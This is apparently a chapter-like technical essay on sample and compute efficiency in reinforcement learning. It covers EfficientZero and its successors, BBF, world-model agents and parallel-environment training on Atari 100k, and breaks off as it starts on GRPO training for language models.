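The smallest MuZero Reanalyse run used 20 million frames per game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, an agent designed to learn from 400,000. EfficientZero is MuZero Reanalyse with a smaller network and three changes to what the network learns. It was the first agent to beat the human reference on both mean and median score after two hours of play.

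### The Atari 100k test

On Atari 100k, an agent learns each of 26 games separately, with a limit of 100,000 environment steps per game, or about two hours of play. The human tester behind the reference scores had about the same amount of time to get used to each game. DQN usually trains for 200 million frames, or about 925 hours. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, note that the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory, so the benchmark omits some of the hardest Atari games.

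The budget limits play but not computation. Ye and colleagues make 120,000 updates on 256 samples each, and the last 20,000 updates come after the agent has stopped playing. That is about 31 million training samples from 100,000 recorded steps, so the agent trains on each step about 300 times on average. Because the benchmark compares scores at a fixed number of steps, it ranks agents by sample efficiency but doesn't measure how many times more steps one agent needs than another to reach the same score.

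Ye and colleagues ran their own implementation of MuZero Reanalyse on this test with EfficientZero's settings. It reached a mean human-normalised score of 56.2% and a median of 22.7%. SPR, an earlier agent that acts without search, reached 70.4% and 41.5%. With so little data, searching in a learned model seemed to offer no advantage. Ye and colleagues blame weak training of the model, reward predictions that go wrong several steps ahead, and value targets based on outdated play.

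### Checking the predicted state against the real one

MuZero's loss is computed from the model's predicted rewards, values and policies, but includes no comparison between a predicted hidden state and what happened in the game. In many games rewards are rare, early value targets are mostly noise, and the policy targets come from searches in the same half-trained model. These signals are enough to train the model with billions of frames, but not with 100,000 steps.

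EfficientZero also learns from the next screen. The network encodes the real next image as a hidden state s_{t+1}, while the model predicts a hidden state ŝ_{t+1} from the current state and the recorded action. Both describe the same moment, so they should agree. A hidden state consists of 64 planes of 6 by 6 numbers, or 2,304 in all, which gives the model far more to learn from at each step than a single reward and value do. The *consistency loss* is

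L_cons = −cos(sg[P₁(s_{t+1})], P₂(P₁(ŝ_{t+1})))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. P₁ and P₂ are small extra networks, an arrangement taken from SimSiam, a method for learning from unlabelled images. The symbol sg, for *stop-gradient*, means that training treats the encoded real state as fixed and only moves the prediction towards it. Without this, the network could minimise the loss by giving every screen the same hidden state. The model predicts five steps ahead, and the loss applies at each of them. The full training loss is

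L = L_reward + L_policy + 0.25 × L_value + 2 × L_cons + c‖θ‖²

To see what the consistency loss changed, Ye and colleagues froze two networks, one trained with the loss and one without, and trained a decoder to turn hidden states back into images. The decoder could recover the screen from encoded states in both networks, but it could recover the basic picture from predicted states only in the network trained with the loss. In the other network, predicted states had drifted away from encoded ones, so a search several steps deep relied on states unlike those that real screens produce.

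SPR had already used a similar loss, but only to improve how an agent without search represents the screen. EfficientZero also uses the improved model to plan. During training it shifts the images by up to four pixels and varies their intensity, but this matters less. Removing these distortions had no clear overall effect in a test on eight games. It raised the score in Asterix from 6,219 to 13,884 and lowered it in Gopher from 2,829 to 1,824.

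### Predicting a sum of rewards

When the search considers an action, it estimates the action's value as

Q(s_t, a) = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1} r_{t+k−1} + γᵏ v_{t+k}

MuZero predicts each reward r from the hidden state at that step. Ye and colleagues explain why this is difficult with a rally in Pong. The ball is heading past a paddle that isn't moving, so the player will clearly lose the point, but it is hard to tell from the current screen on exactly which step. The exact step doesn't matter to the search, which uses only the sum of the rewards, but a model that predicts every step separately can get that sum wrong. If the ball seems to cross the line in two successive predicted states, the model may count the lost point twice, and if it seems to cross in neither, the model misses the point.

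EfficientZero predicts the sum directly. Ye and colleagues call this sum the *value prefix*, because it comes before the final value in the formula:

value prefix = f(s_t, ŝ_{t+1}, …, ŝ_{t+k−1})

The function f is an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. If the player loses the point on the fourth step, the training targets for the first five sums are 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1, ignoring the discount. A model that predicts the lost point one step early gets only the third sum wrong.

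Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 100,000 steps, recorded from a half-trained Pong agent, with some set aside for validation. Predicting individual rewards gave a lower error on the training data, but a much higher error on the validation data when the model predicted five steps ahead. The network had apparently memorised when points were scored in the recordings, which didn't help it predict rewards in new play.

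### Using fewer rewards from older play

As with Reanalyse, the value target contains rewards that an older policy earned. The problem is worse here because the policy changes quickly during a short run and the agent has to reuse its earliest play until the end. EfficientZero therefore uses fewer recorded rewards as a sample ages, and then searches again from the point where it stops:

z_t = u_{t+1} + γ u_{t+2} + … + γ^{l−1} u_{t+l} + γˡ ν_{t+l}

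l = 5 − ⌊age / 30,000⌋, but at least 1

The u terms are recorded rewards, ν is the average value found by a new search with a recent network, and age is the number of updates since the agent recorded the sample. A fresh sample contributes five rewards, one 45,000 updates old four, and one 100,000 updates old two.

Suppose an early version of the agent earned a reward of 1 on its first step and nothing on the next four, ending in a corner where the network predicts only 2 more. A search from the state after two steps, before the mistake, gives an average value of 6. EfficientZero discounts by 0.988 per step, so a target that uses all five recorded rewards is 1 + 0.988⁵ × 2, or about 2.9. A target that uses only the first two is 1 + 0.988² × 6, or about 6.9, which is closer to what the current agent could achieve.

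Ye and colleagues compared the targets in Up'n Down, a driving game, with values estimated from the final network's play. For samples from early in training, the correction reduced the average error from 0.657 to 0.569.

The second search doubles the compute for refreshing targets, because the policy target needs a search at step t and the value target needs another at step t + l. In eight games, Ye and colleagues removed the two halves of the correction one at a time.

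| Game | Full correction | Always five rewards | No second search | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,219 | 3,263 | 6,288 | 2,706 |
| Breakout | 389 | 427 | 388 | 469 |
| Demon Attack | 10,537 | 9,211 | 10,063 | 8,641 |
| Gopher | 2,829 | 2,459 | 2,651 | 2,275 |
| Pong | 19.8 | 19.2 | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| Q*bert | 15,269 | 7,945 | 14,738 | 3,948 |
| Seaquest | 1,321 | 1,292 | 876 | 1,248 |
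| Up'n Down | 10,238 | 4,772 | 9,926 | 3,240 |

In the three games where the correction helped most (Asterix, Q*bert and Up'n Down), nearly all of the benefit came from using fewer old rewards, which takes no extra compute. The second search made a large difference only in Pong and Seaquest. Without the second search, an agent would probably keep most of its score while doing about half as much searching.

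### Scores, and what each change contributed

| Agent | Frames per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Reanalyse | 400,000 | 56.2% | 22.7% |
| SPR | 400,000 | 70.4% | 41.5% |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| EfficientZero without the consistency loss | 400,000 | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| EfficientZero without the value prefix | 400,000 | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| EfficientZero without the value correction | 400,000 | 147.5% | 83.6% |
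| DQN | 200 million | 220% | 95.9% |

EfficientZero beat the human tester in 14 of the 26 games. Its mean human-normalised score of 194% depends heavily on Breakout, where it scored 414 to the tester's 30.5, or 1,432% when normalised. Without Breakout, the mean would be about 145%. Feigenbaum and colleagues name Boxing and Krull as two more games that inflate the mean. The median is midway between Q*bert at 102% and Pong at 116%, only just above human level. The agent reached 2% of human level in Seaquest and 0.1% in Private Eye.

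Removing the consistency loss hurt most, lowering the score in 21 of the 26 games. Removing the value prefix affected the mean about as much as removing the value correction, but it lowered the median much further. Without the value prefix, the score fell only from 20.1 to 16.8 in Pong, but from 13,782 to 6,360 in Q*bert. These scores don't fit well with Ye and colleagues' suggestion that the value prefix matters more in games with rare rewards, such as Pong, than in games with frequent ones, such as Q*bert.

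These figures are also noisy. EfficientZero's scores are averages of three training runs per game, and in Asterix the three runs scored 15,031, 18,422 and 43,220. In Breakout, the version without the consistency loss scored 237 in the main ablation but 12 in the eight-game test of image distortions. Using the lower figure would reduce that version's mean over all 26 games from 88% to 58%. The consistency loss clearly helps, but the size of its contribution is uncertain.

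Some of the gains would shrink with more data. When Ye and colleagues trained with plentiful samples, the consistency loss still sped up learning considerably. The value prefix helped early in training but made little difference later, and the value correction was unnecessary.

### The compute behind a 500-fold saving

EfficientZero roughly matched DQN's performance with one five-hundredth of the frames, with a slightly lower mean score and a slightly higher median. This is a real gain in sample efficiency, though DQN's developers weren't trying to save frames. Feigenbaum and colleagues give DQN's replay ratio as 0.25, or one update for every four steps. EfficientZero made more than one update per step.

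EfficientZero used less than 0.2% of its search playouts to play the game, and the rest to refresh its training targets. It ran one search of 50 playouts for each of its 100,000 actions, or 5 million playouts in total. Refreshing the targets for 31 million training samples took about 3 billion playouts, assuming one search for the policy and one for the value per sample. That figure is closer to 15 billion if each of the five positions in a training sequence gets its own pair of searches, as the loss formula implies.

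DQN needed fewer network evaluations than this. Its 200 million frames correspond to 50 million steps and 12.5 million updates. Each update used a batch of 32 samples, and each sample took about as much compute as four evaluations, so the whole run took the equivalent of about 1.7 billion evaluations. Judging from their layer sizes, an EfficientZero playout and a DQN evaluation each take roughly 10 million multiplications. EfficientZero thus used 500 times fewer frames than DQN but probably at least twice as much arithmetic. It saved emulator time, but an emulator running at full speed on one processor can produce even 200 million frames in about nine hours.

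EfficientZero compares more favourably with MuZero. Ye and colleagues report that 100,000 training steps take 7 hours on 4 GPUs, or 28 GPU-hours. The MuZero run with 20 million frames took about a week on one V100, or 168 GPU-hours, and reached a median of 126.6% over 57 games. EfficientZero reached 109.0% over its 26 games with one-fiftieth of the frames and about one-sixth of the GPU-hours. These ratios are rough because the GPUs and games differ, but compute evidently fell much less than the number of frames did.

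Part of that saving in compute comes from the smaller network. EfficientZero's dynamics function has one residual block, compared with 16 in MuZero's. Ye and colleagues found that the smaller network was enough for so little data. They also wrote the tree search in C++ and ran many searches in parallel. The original MuZero used far more hardware per game but also reached far higher scores, so EfficientZero's lower hardware use is not a gain in compute efficiency.

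Other groups found EfficientZero slower to train than the 7 hours suggest. Gigglebit Studios' *EfficientZero Remastered*, a project to make the training more stable, needed one to two days on a single A100 with 32 processor cores and cost about $50 per game. That is 24 to 48 GPU-hours, close to the original figure, although an A100 is a powerful chip. The retrained agents did very well in Breakout but fell short of the published scores, and tended to stop improving between 75,000 and 100,000 steps. *Accelerating Monte Carlo Tree Search with Probability Tree State Abstraction* (2023) reports that EfficientZero uses samples more efficiently than MuZero but takes longer to converge on the same hardware because its network is more complex.

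These training times have led to work aimed only at making training faster. *SpeedyZero* spreads EfficientZero's training over a distributed system, on the grounds that sample-efficient agents with learned models often take much longer to train than model-free agents. ReZero, which reuses values from later steps to shorten searches, took between a quarter and half of MuZero's time per 100,000 steps in most of the games Xuan and colleagues tested.

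### EfficientZero V2: continuous actions and less searching

EfficientZero chooses from a fixed list of actions, so it can't directly control a robot arm, where each joint can receive any amount of force. Ye and colleagues therefore divided each joint's range into five settings. Six joints give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, far too many for a search of 50 playouts, so they tested only three simple control tasks. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the search with one that examines only a sample of the possible actions.

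Their method extends the Gumbel search designed for AlphaZero-style programs with few playouts. In games with a fixed list of actions, it picks K candidates by taking the highest values of

g(a) + log p(a)

where p(a) is the network's probability for the action and g(a) is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. This is equivalent to drawing K different actions according to their probabilities. The search then divides its playouts evenly among the candidates, discards the worse half and repeats. In Atari, V2 uses 8 candidates and 16 playouts. It can give each candidate one playout, the best four another, and the best two two more each, which makes 16. EfficientZero used 50.

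For continuous actions, the policy is a bell curve over possible forces. V2 draws some candidates from this curve and others from a flatter version, so that it also tries actions that are unlikely under the policy. Wang and colleagues show that the chosen action is at least as good as the policy's average, because the best of several candidates can't be worse than the average of those drawn from the policy. This guarantee depends on accurate action values, but the values come from the learned model, so a poor model can still lead the search to a worse action.

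V2 also changes the value target for old samples. It drops the recorded rewards entirely and uses the average value from the search:

V_S(s₀) = (1/N) × Σₙ (r̂₀ + γ r̂₁ + … + γ^{H(n)} V̂(ŝ_{H(n)}))

N is the number of playouts, H(n) is the depth that playout n reaches, and the rewards r̂ and the final value V̂ are predictions. The search that refreshes the policy target already computes this average, so the value target needs no second search. If V2 made the same updates as EfficientZero, refreshing both targets for a position would take 16 playouts instead of 100.

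Schrittwieser and colleagues found that ignoring recorded rewards throughout training slightly lowered MuZero's scores. V2 avoids this by using them for the first 40,000 training steps, when the model is inaccurate, and afterwards for only the newest 20,000 samples, which came from policies close to the current one. Wang and colleagues tested this mixed target in three Atari games by replacing it with one that always uses recorded rewards. Scores fell from 61,810 to 26,023 in Asterix, from 16,058 to 9,463 in Q*bert, and from 15,224 to 13,726 in Up'n Down.

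They then compared V2 with other agents on 66 tasks, made up of the 26 Atari games and 40 simulated control tasks with budgets of 50,000 to 200,000 steps. Half of the control tasks supply measurements such as joint positions, and the other half supply only images. The main competing agent was DreamerV3, which trains its policy on imagined play in a learned model.

| Test | EfficientZero V2 | DreamerV3 | Strongest other agent |
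|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k, mean | 242.8% | 112.0% | BBF, 224.7% |
| Atari 100k, median | 128.6% | 49.0% | EfficientZero, 109.0% |
| Control from measurements, mean of 20 tasks | 723.2 | 517.1 | TD-MPC2, 740.9 |
| Control from images, mean of 20 tasks | 726.1 | 498.5 | CURL, 437.3 |

Wang and colleagues report better results than DreamerV3 on 50 of the 66 tasks. *NASDAQ* (2026) instead uses the 125% Atari mean from DreamerV3's own paper, which is still about half of V2's. BBF, an agent that doesn't search and trains in less time than EfficientZero, comes much closer to V2's mean but has a median of 91.7%.

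V2 scored higher than EfficientZero in 21 of the 26 Atari games, but Asterix and Demon Attack account for about 37 of the 48 percentage points by which the mean rose. In Freeway, V2 scored 0, while EfficientZero scored 21.8. V2's advantage over other agents also narrows as they all receive more data.

V2 saves the most compute when choosing actions. In a simulated running task, it used 47 million operations per decision. TD-MPC2, an agent that plans by predicting 9,216 hidden states per decision, used about 770 times as many. Training times differed far less. V2 took 2.7 hours per 100,000 training steps, and TD-MPC2 took 3.3. Fast decisions matter for a robot with a small onboard computer, but they do little to reduce total training compute when most of it goes into updates and target searches.

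In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) extended V2 to a single network that learns many humanoid control tasks at once. They kept the consistency loss and refreshed every policy target with a new search, but went back to predicting individual rewards. They replaced V2's fixed rule for old samples with several value outputs that estimate each state, and the target relies more on recorded rewards where these estimates diverge. On a set of difficult humanoid tasks, the agent matched or beat strong competing methods with at most a million environment steps. Liu and colleagues argue that training on many tasks reduces the samples needed because the tasks share the same physics, so experience from each one also improves the model used for the others.

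## Few samples with heavy training, or many samples with light training

EfficientZero trained on each recorded step about 300 times, and DQN about 8 times. When two agents differ this much in training per step, their scores after equal amounts of play don't show how much of the gap comes from better methods and how much from more training.

### A retuned Rainbow

SimPLe, the 2019 agent for which the 100,000-step budget was set, learned mostly from steps generated by its own model. It appeared to need far less play than Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN. *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency* (Kielak, 2020) attributed most of this advantage to extra training.

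Rainbow updates its network once every four steps, a replay ratio of 0.25. SimPLe generated at least 800,000 steps from its model for every 6,400 real ones. A learner that made one update for every four steps, real or generated, would make at least 31.5 updates per real step, or 126 times as many as Rainbow. Kielak argues that generated steps can contain no more information about the game than the real steps the model learned from, but that they give the agent more training.

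To test this, Kielak let Rainbow make 8 updates per step, shortened its phase of random exploration and refreshed its target network more often. After 100,000 steps, the retuned agent beat SimPLe in 13 of the 26 games and lost in the other 13. It finished training within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. It also beat the version of Rainbow from the SimPLe paper in all 26 games. In Freeway, where SimPLe had shown its largest gain, the SimPLe paper's Rainbow scored 0.1, SimPLe 16.7 and the retuned Rainbow 25.

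Kielak found the same pattern with Episodic Backward Update, a method that trains on whole episodes from the last step to the first. It had beaten standard DQN in 20 of 25 games, but it beat a DQN that updated after every step in only 14.

SimPLe still beat the retuned Rainbow in Pong, 12.8 to 1.3, so these results don't show that learned models are useless. Later agents with learned models improved a great deal, though they still lose in some games. *NASDAQ* lists an enhanced Rainbow at 223 points in Amidar and 28 in Boxing, compared with 97 and 82 for DreamerV3. But Kielak's experiment does show that the old algorithm could have achieved part of the apparent gain in sample efficiency with more updates.

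### BBF: eight updates for every step

Heavy training is also central to BBF, the agent without search whose mean score came close to EfficientZero V2's. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Bigger, Better, Faster*. BBF builds on SPR, which builds on Rainbow. Its network estimates Q, the value of each possible action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

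BBF makes 8 updates per step, each on 32 samples. Over 100,000 steps, it makes 800,000 updates and trains on each recorded step 256 times on average. That is close to EfficientZero's figure, but EfficientZero runs tree searches to compute its training targets. BBF computes its targets without search, by summing recorded rewards, as Reanalyse's value target does, and adding the network's highest estimate of Q.

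BBF uses a 15-layer network with layers four times the standard width. Widening the network doesn't help by itself. The scores of SR-SPR, the agent on which BBF is based, peaked at one to two times the standard width and then collapsed. Several other changes let BBF benefit from the larger network:

- **Resets.** After every 40,000 updates, BBF replaces the weights of its final layers with random ones and moves those of its convolutional layers halfway towards random values. SR-SPR had moved them only 20% of the way.
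- **A shrinking update horizon.** The number of recorded rewards in the target, n, falls from 10 to 3 over the first 10,000 updates after each reset. Just after a reset the network's estimates are poor, so it helps to rely on more recorded rewards. Once the estimates improve, a shorter horizon limits the bias from old play.
- **A rising discount factor.** Over the same 10,000 updates, γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 5% of its size at first and 74% later, so the network learns short-term consequences first.
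- **Weight decay.** Every update also shrinks the weights slightly, which limits overfitting. The benefit grows with the replay ratio.

BBF also keeps SPR's extra task of predicting its own future hidden states, which resembles EfficientZero's consistency loss. Removing that task lowered scores substantially. Schwarzer and colleagues removed the learned noise that SPR had added to its last two layers for exploration. This saved compute, because the noise multiplied the arithmetic of each evaluation by 2.5, and it had no significant effect on scores.

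Results are reported as an *interquartile mean*, which is the average of the human-normalised scores from all runs in all games after the lowest and highest quarters are discarded. This prevents games like Breakout from dominating the result. BBF's interquartile mean is just above 100%, similar to EfficientZero's.

| Agent | Time per game | Hardware | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 10 hours | Half of an A100, one processor | 5 |
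| SR-SPR, 16 updates per step | 24 hours | A quarter of an A100, one processor | 6 |
| EfficientZero | 8.5 hours | 4 GPUs, about 512 processor cores | 34 |
| IRIS, an agent with a learned model | 1 week | Half of an A100 | 84 |

The last column multiplies time by the number of GPUs. EfficientZero finishes sooner than BBF on the hardware in the table but uses almost seven times as many GPU-hours. Schwarzer and colleagues report that BBF's saving over EfficientZero is at least a factor of four, and elsewhere say that BBF trains in about 6 hours on a single GPU.

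### Why heavy reuse fails without resets

With a high replay ratio, an agent trains most heavily on its earliest experience, because those samples are available for longest. If BBF drew its training samples evenly from everything recorded so far, it would use the sample recorded at step s about

256 × ln(100,000 / s)

times by the end of the run. That is about 1,180 times for step 1,000, 180 times for step 50,000 and 27 times for step 90,000. BBF actually favours samples with large prediction errors, so the real counts differ, but the imbalance remains. The steps that receive the most training come from a nearly random player.

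Nikishin and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks trained heavily on few samples overfit to early experience, which can leave them with poor policies. Overfitting is worse here than in image classification, where the labels are correct, because the training targets include the network's own estimates. Errors in those estimates can carry over into the next update.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for moving left, and the next screen looks almost the same. Training raises the estimated value of moving left on the first screen and, because the screens are similar, on the second. The target for the first screen uses the highest value on the second, which is now likely to be the value of moving left, so the target and the estimate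 both rise. If the agent keeps training on this step, the estimate approaches r / (1 − γ), which is 333 with a discount factor of 0.997, even if the agent can collect the reward only once.

In the game Alien, Chen and colleagues found that the highest-valued next action matched the previous one unusually often. This is weak evidence by itself, since continuing in the same direction is often right. In their tests, a constraint that breaks the loop clearly improved scores in Alien but made little difference to scores, or slightly lowered them, in three other games.

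Heavy reuse also makes the network's weights more uneven. As Chen and colleagues raised the replay ratio from 1 to 2 and then 4, the largest weight in each layer grew relative to a high percentile of that layer's weights, mostly in the layers after the image encoder. A few weights had grown very large while most had changed little. Chen and colleagues link this imbalance to a loss of *plasticity*, the network's ability to keep learning when its targets change.

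A reset removes the oversized weights and the habits learned from early play but keeps the recorded experience. The network then learns again from a buffer that contains more and better play than at the previous reset. At 8 updates per step, BBF resets after every 5,000 steps of play, so it relearns the game about 20 times. Schwarzer and colleagues report that D'Oro and colleagues had already used resets to raise SR-SPR's replay ratio to 16 without losing performance.

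Resets also discard useful learning. Chen and colleagues reset a layer only when its weights became too unbalanced, and found a clear benefit in just one of four games. The effect of the replay ratio also varied by game in their tests. Alien and Amidar improved up to 4 updates per step, Bank Heist kept improving up to 8, and Breakout did best with few updates. BBF's average over 26 games rises steadily with the replay ratio, though performance in some of those games could still be getting worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that their resets come too late at high ratios because too many updates take place between checks of the weights.

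### The price of an extra update

BBF's training time depends almost entirely on the number of updates. A run of 40,000 steps at 2 updates per step makes 80,000 updates and takes one hour on half of an A100. The full run at 8 updates per step makes ten times as many updates and takes ten times as long. Both runs make 160,000 updates per GPU-hour.

Schwarzer and colleagues ran BBF at both replay ratios on 55 Atari games, with a 25% chance at every step that the game would repeat the agent's previous action. The two ratios can therefore be compared at about the same strength, DQN's score after 50 million steps.

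| Updates per step | Steps to reach DQN's final score | Updates | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 100,000 | 800,000 | 5 |
| 2 | Fewer than 200,000 | Fewer than 400,000 | Less than 2.5 |

The version with fewer updates per step apparently needed up to twice as many samples but at most half as much compute. This comparison is rough because the match at 8 updates per step is approximate.

BBF uses about two and a half more GPU-hours with 8 updates per step than with 2, and avoids little more than a minute of emulation. This tradeoff looks poor for an emulator, though it could be good for a robot.

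Sample-efficient agents don't always keep their lead when more data is available. When Schwarzer and colleagues extended training to a million steps at 2 updates per step, SPR and SR-SPR stagnated, and most of SR-SPR's advantage over SPR disappeared. BBF kept improving and reached the score that Rainbow gets after 20 million steps. This longer run took 2.5 times as much compute as the standard run at 8 updates per step.

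An agent can also use extra compute to train several networks. Feigenbaum and colleagues trained five copies of BBF's network together and averaged their estimates, which makes the training targets less noisy. Each network's targets need evaluations from all five, so the ensemble makes 25 target evaluations where BBF makes one. At 2 updates per step, the ensemble raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96% and used 8.1 times the compute. One network with a similar total number of weights scored 72% and used 14 times the compute.

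More updates seem to be a better use of compute than the ensemble. Chen and colleagues list an interquartile mean of 104.5% for BBF at 8 updates per step instead of 2. That is a larger improvement than the ensemble gave, for about half the additional compute. The comparison is not exact because the scores come from different groups, and Feigenbaum and colleagues expect their ensemble to improve at higher replay ratios too.

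### World-model agents in 2026

SimPLe and DreamerV3 also train heavily, but on imagined play inside a learned model of the game, called a *world model*. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* gives training times for five such agents, each on an RTX 3090 GPU. The scores below come from *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

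| Agent | Hours per game | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 4 to 4.5 | 48.7% |
| STORM | 5 to 5.5 | 56.1% |
| TWISTER | 10 to 11 | not listed |
| Simulus | 23 to 25 | 99.0% |
| DIAMOND | 145 to 150 | 64.1% |

All five use the same 100,000 steps of play, but their training times differ by a factor of more than 30. DIAMOND takes six times as long to train as Simulus and scores much lower. Its model generates images by *diffusion*, which starts from noise and removes it in repeated passes through a network, so every imagined frame takes a lot of compute. Training DIAMOND on all 26 games would take one of these GPUs about 160 days, compared with less than five days for DreamerV3.

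Two 2026 methods raised Simulus's score by changing what its world model predicts. Simulus divides each frame into *tokens*, which are codes for parts of the image, and predicts the tokens of the next frame. Predicting them separately can make an object appear twice or vanish. Kim and colleagues add a step that decides, for each position in the new frame, whether to copy a token from the previous frame or generate a new one. It can copy each old token only once, so one object can't turn into two. This raised Simulus's interquartile mean from 99.0% to 109.2%.

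The extra step lengthened training of a similar agent by about 4%, from 46.3 to 48.2 hours, in Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game. If the overhead is similar on Atari, the step improves sample efficiency with almost no extra compute per sample. In Craftax-classic, though, most of the improvement came from a better way of encoding each token's position in space and time, which Kim and colleagues adopted from earlier work.

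Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, train the model to predict both the next frame and which parts of the screen will change. Training can then concentrate on a moving ball instead of an unchanging background. When they added this to Simulus, its interquartile mean rose from 91.3% to 100.4%.

The two papers use different baseline scores for the same agent, 99.0% and 91.3%. This gap is nearly as large as either reported gain, so the ranking of the leading agents is uncertain.

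| Agent | Type | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | Search in a learned model | 242.8% | 128.6% | not listed |
| BBF | No model | 224.7% | 91.7% | 104.5% |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | No model | 179.9% | 104.5% | 107.0% |
| Simulus with event prediction | Imagined play | 181.8% | 77.3% | 100.4% |
| Simulus with token copying | Imagined play | not listed | not listed | 109.2% |

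*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, a 2025 paper on the agent EMERALD, named EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on the benchmark. V2 still has a higher mean and median than the newer agents for which those figures are listed. Peng and colleagues exclude agents that search, on grounds of fairness, and Kim and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also leave V2 out of their main comparisons. Simulus with token copying has the highest interquartile mean in the table, but that doesn't establish an overall record. BBF, which has no world model, is still within a few percentage points of that score three years later.

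World models may also contribute less than the agents' scores suggest. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* tests this by freezing each agent's finished world model and training a new policy entirely inside it. Simulus scored 20.8 in Pong, but the new policy trained in its model scored −11.6 in the real game. The new policies did worse than the original agents in 23 of the 26 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM.

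A possible explanation is that these models are accurate only near the agent's recent play. During normal training, fresh experience keeps correcting the model, which supplies many variations on real steps instead of a complete simulation of the game. Kielak takes a similar view of SimPLe. A further test supports this explanation only in part, since freezing the model during training while the policy kept learning hurt DreamerV3 and DIAMOND but not Simulus. Each agent had only one training run.

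### Running a thousand games at once

When simulation takes little compute, an agent can collect many more samples and train on each only a few times. Developers make this practical by running hundreds or thousands of copies of a simulator at once, often on the same GPU as the agent's network. The network then chooses actions for every copy in a single call.

Gallici and colleagues introduced PQN in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024). It applies the approach of many samples with light training to the same kind of value learning as DQN. A thousand games at different stages provide a varied batch without a replay buffer, so PQN trains on fresh samples and then discards them. It also has no target network, and keeps learning stable by normalising the outputs of the network's layers. Gallici and colleagues report that PQN trains up to 50 times faster than DQN without needing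 more samples.

FastTD3 (Seo et al., 2025) does something similar for simulated humanoid robots. It keeps a replay buffer but combines parallel simulation with very large training batches. Seo et al. report that it solves a range of humanoid tasks in under three hours on one A100 GPU.

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) trains its PQN-based Atari agents for a total of 50 million steps, 500 times the Atari 100k budget, in 1,024 parallel environments. The agents collect 32 steps from each environment before each round of training, or 32,768 samples at a time, so a complete run has about 1,500 rounds of play and training.

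The table compares DQN and BBF with a parallel agent that has these settings, assuming the parallel agent splits each round's samples into 32 batches and trains on all of them twice. As before, training on a sample takes about as much compute as three evaluations. DQN and BBF need one more evaluation to compute the target, whereas the parallel agent can reuse values it computed while playing.

| | DQN | BBF | Parallel agent |
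|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 50 million | 100,000 | 50 million |
| Times each step is used in training | 8 | 256 | 2 |
| Evaluations for choosing actions | 50 million | 0.1 million | 50 million |
| Training, in equivalent evaluations | 1,600 million | 102 million | 300 million |
| Action choices made in sequence | 50 million | 100,000 | 49,000 |
| Updates made in sequence | 12.5 million | 800,000 | 98,000 |

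The parallel agent uses the same number of samples as DQN but about a fifth as many evaluations, because it trains on each sample twice instead of eight times. If both agents reach the same score, the parallel agent is about five times as compute-efficient and equally sample-efficient.

Compared with BBF, the parallel agent uses 500 times as many samples but only about 3.4 times as many evaluations, because it trains on each sample 128 times less. Which agent uses more compute then depends on the size of the network. Making a convolutional layer four times as wide multiplies its arithmetic by about 16, since it has four times as many inputs and four times as many outputs. If the parallel agent used BBF's network at the standard width, its 350 million evaluations would take as much arithmetic as 22 million of BBF's, or about a fifth of BBF's total. If both agents reached the same score, the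 parallel agent would be 500 times less sample-efficient but roughly five times more compute-efficient, leaving out the emulator. A standard-width network can be enough when fresh data is plentiful, but nobody has tested whether the scores would be equal with these settings.

Elapsed time depends instead on the critical path, as it did in Braun's chess system. DQN has to choose an action before it can see the next screen, so it must make its 50 million choices one after another. The parallel agent chooses 1,024 actions at once, so it needs only about 49,000 rounds. It also makes fewer, larger updates. A GPU takes little more time to process a large batch of small inputs than a single one, until the batch is big enough to keep the whole chip busy.

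The sequence of operations is more than 400 times shorter than DQN's, but the number of evaluations falls only by a factor of five. Part of a reported speed-up such as PQN's factor of 50 therefore comes from using hardware that would otherwise sit idle, so the speed-up can't be read as a gain in compute efficiency. Using the idle hardware does reduce the bill for a rented GPU, even when the amount of arithmetic stays the same.

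Adding more environments doesn't reduce the compute needed for simulation either. If a simulator ran only at the speed of the original Atari console, 60 frames a second on each processor core, the parallel agent's 50 million steps would take about 926 core-hours. Using 1,024 cores would cut the time to under an hour, but not the number of core-hours. BBF's 100,000 steps would take less than two core-hours. With a simulator this slow, the parallel agent could finish first and still use more compute in total, because the extra simulation could easily outweigh BBF's five GPU-hours of training.

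## Language models: generated answers as samples, and prior training in place of interaction

Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict existing text. For reinforcement learning, they then give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or a coding task with tests. A sample is one complete answer, including the reasoning that precedes it, or a whole run of actions and replies if the model uses tools. As with the parallel Atari agents, developers usually train the model only lightly on each sample. But a sample takes far more compute to produce than an Atari one, because the model has to write it one token at a time.

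The most common method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and compares them:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

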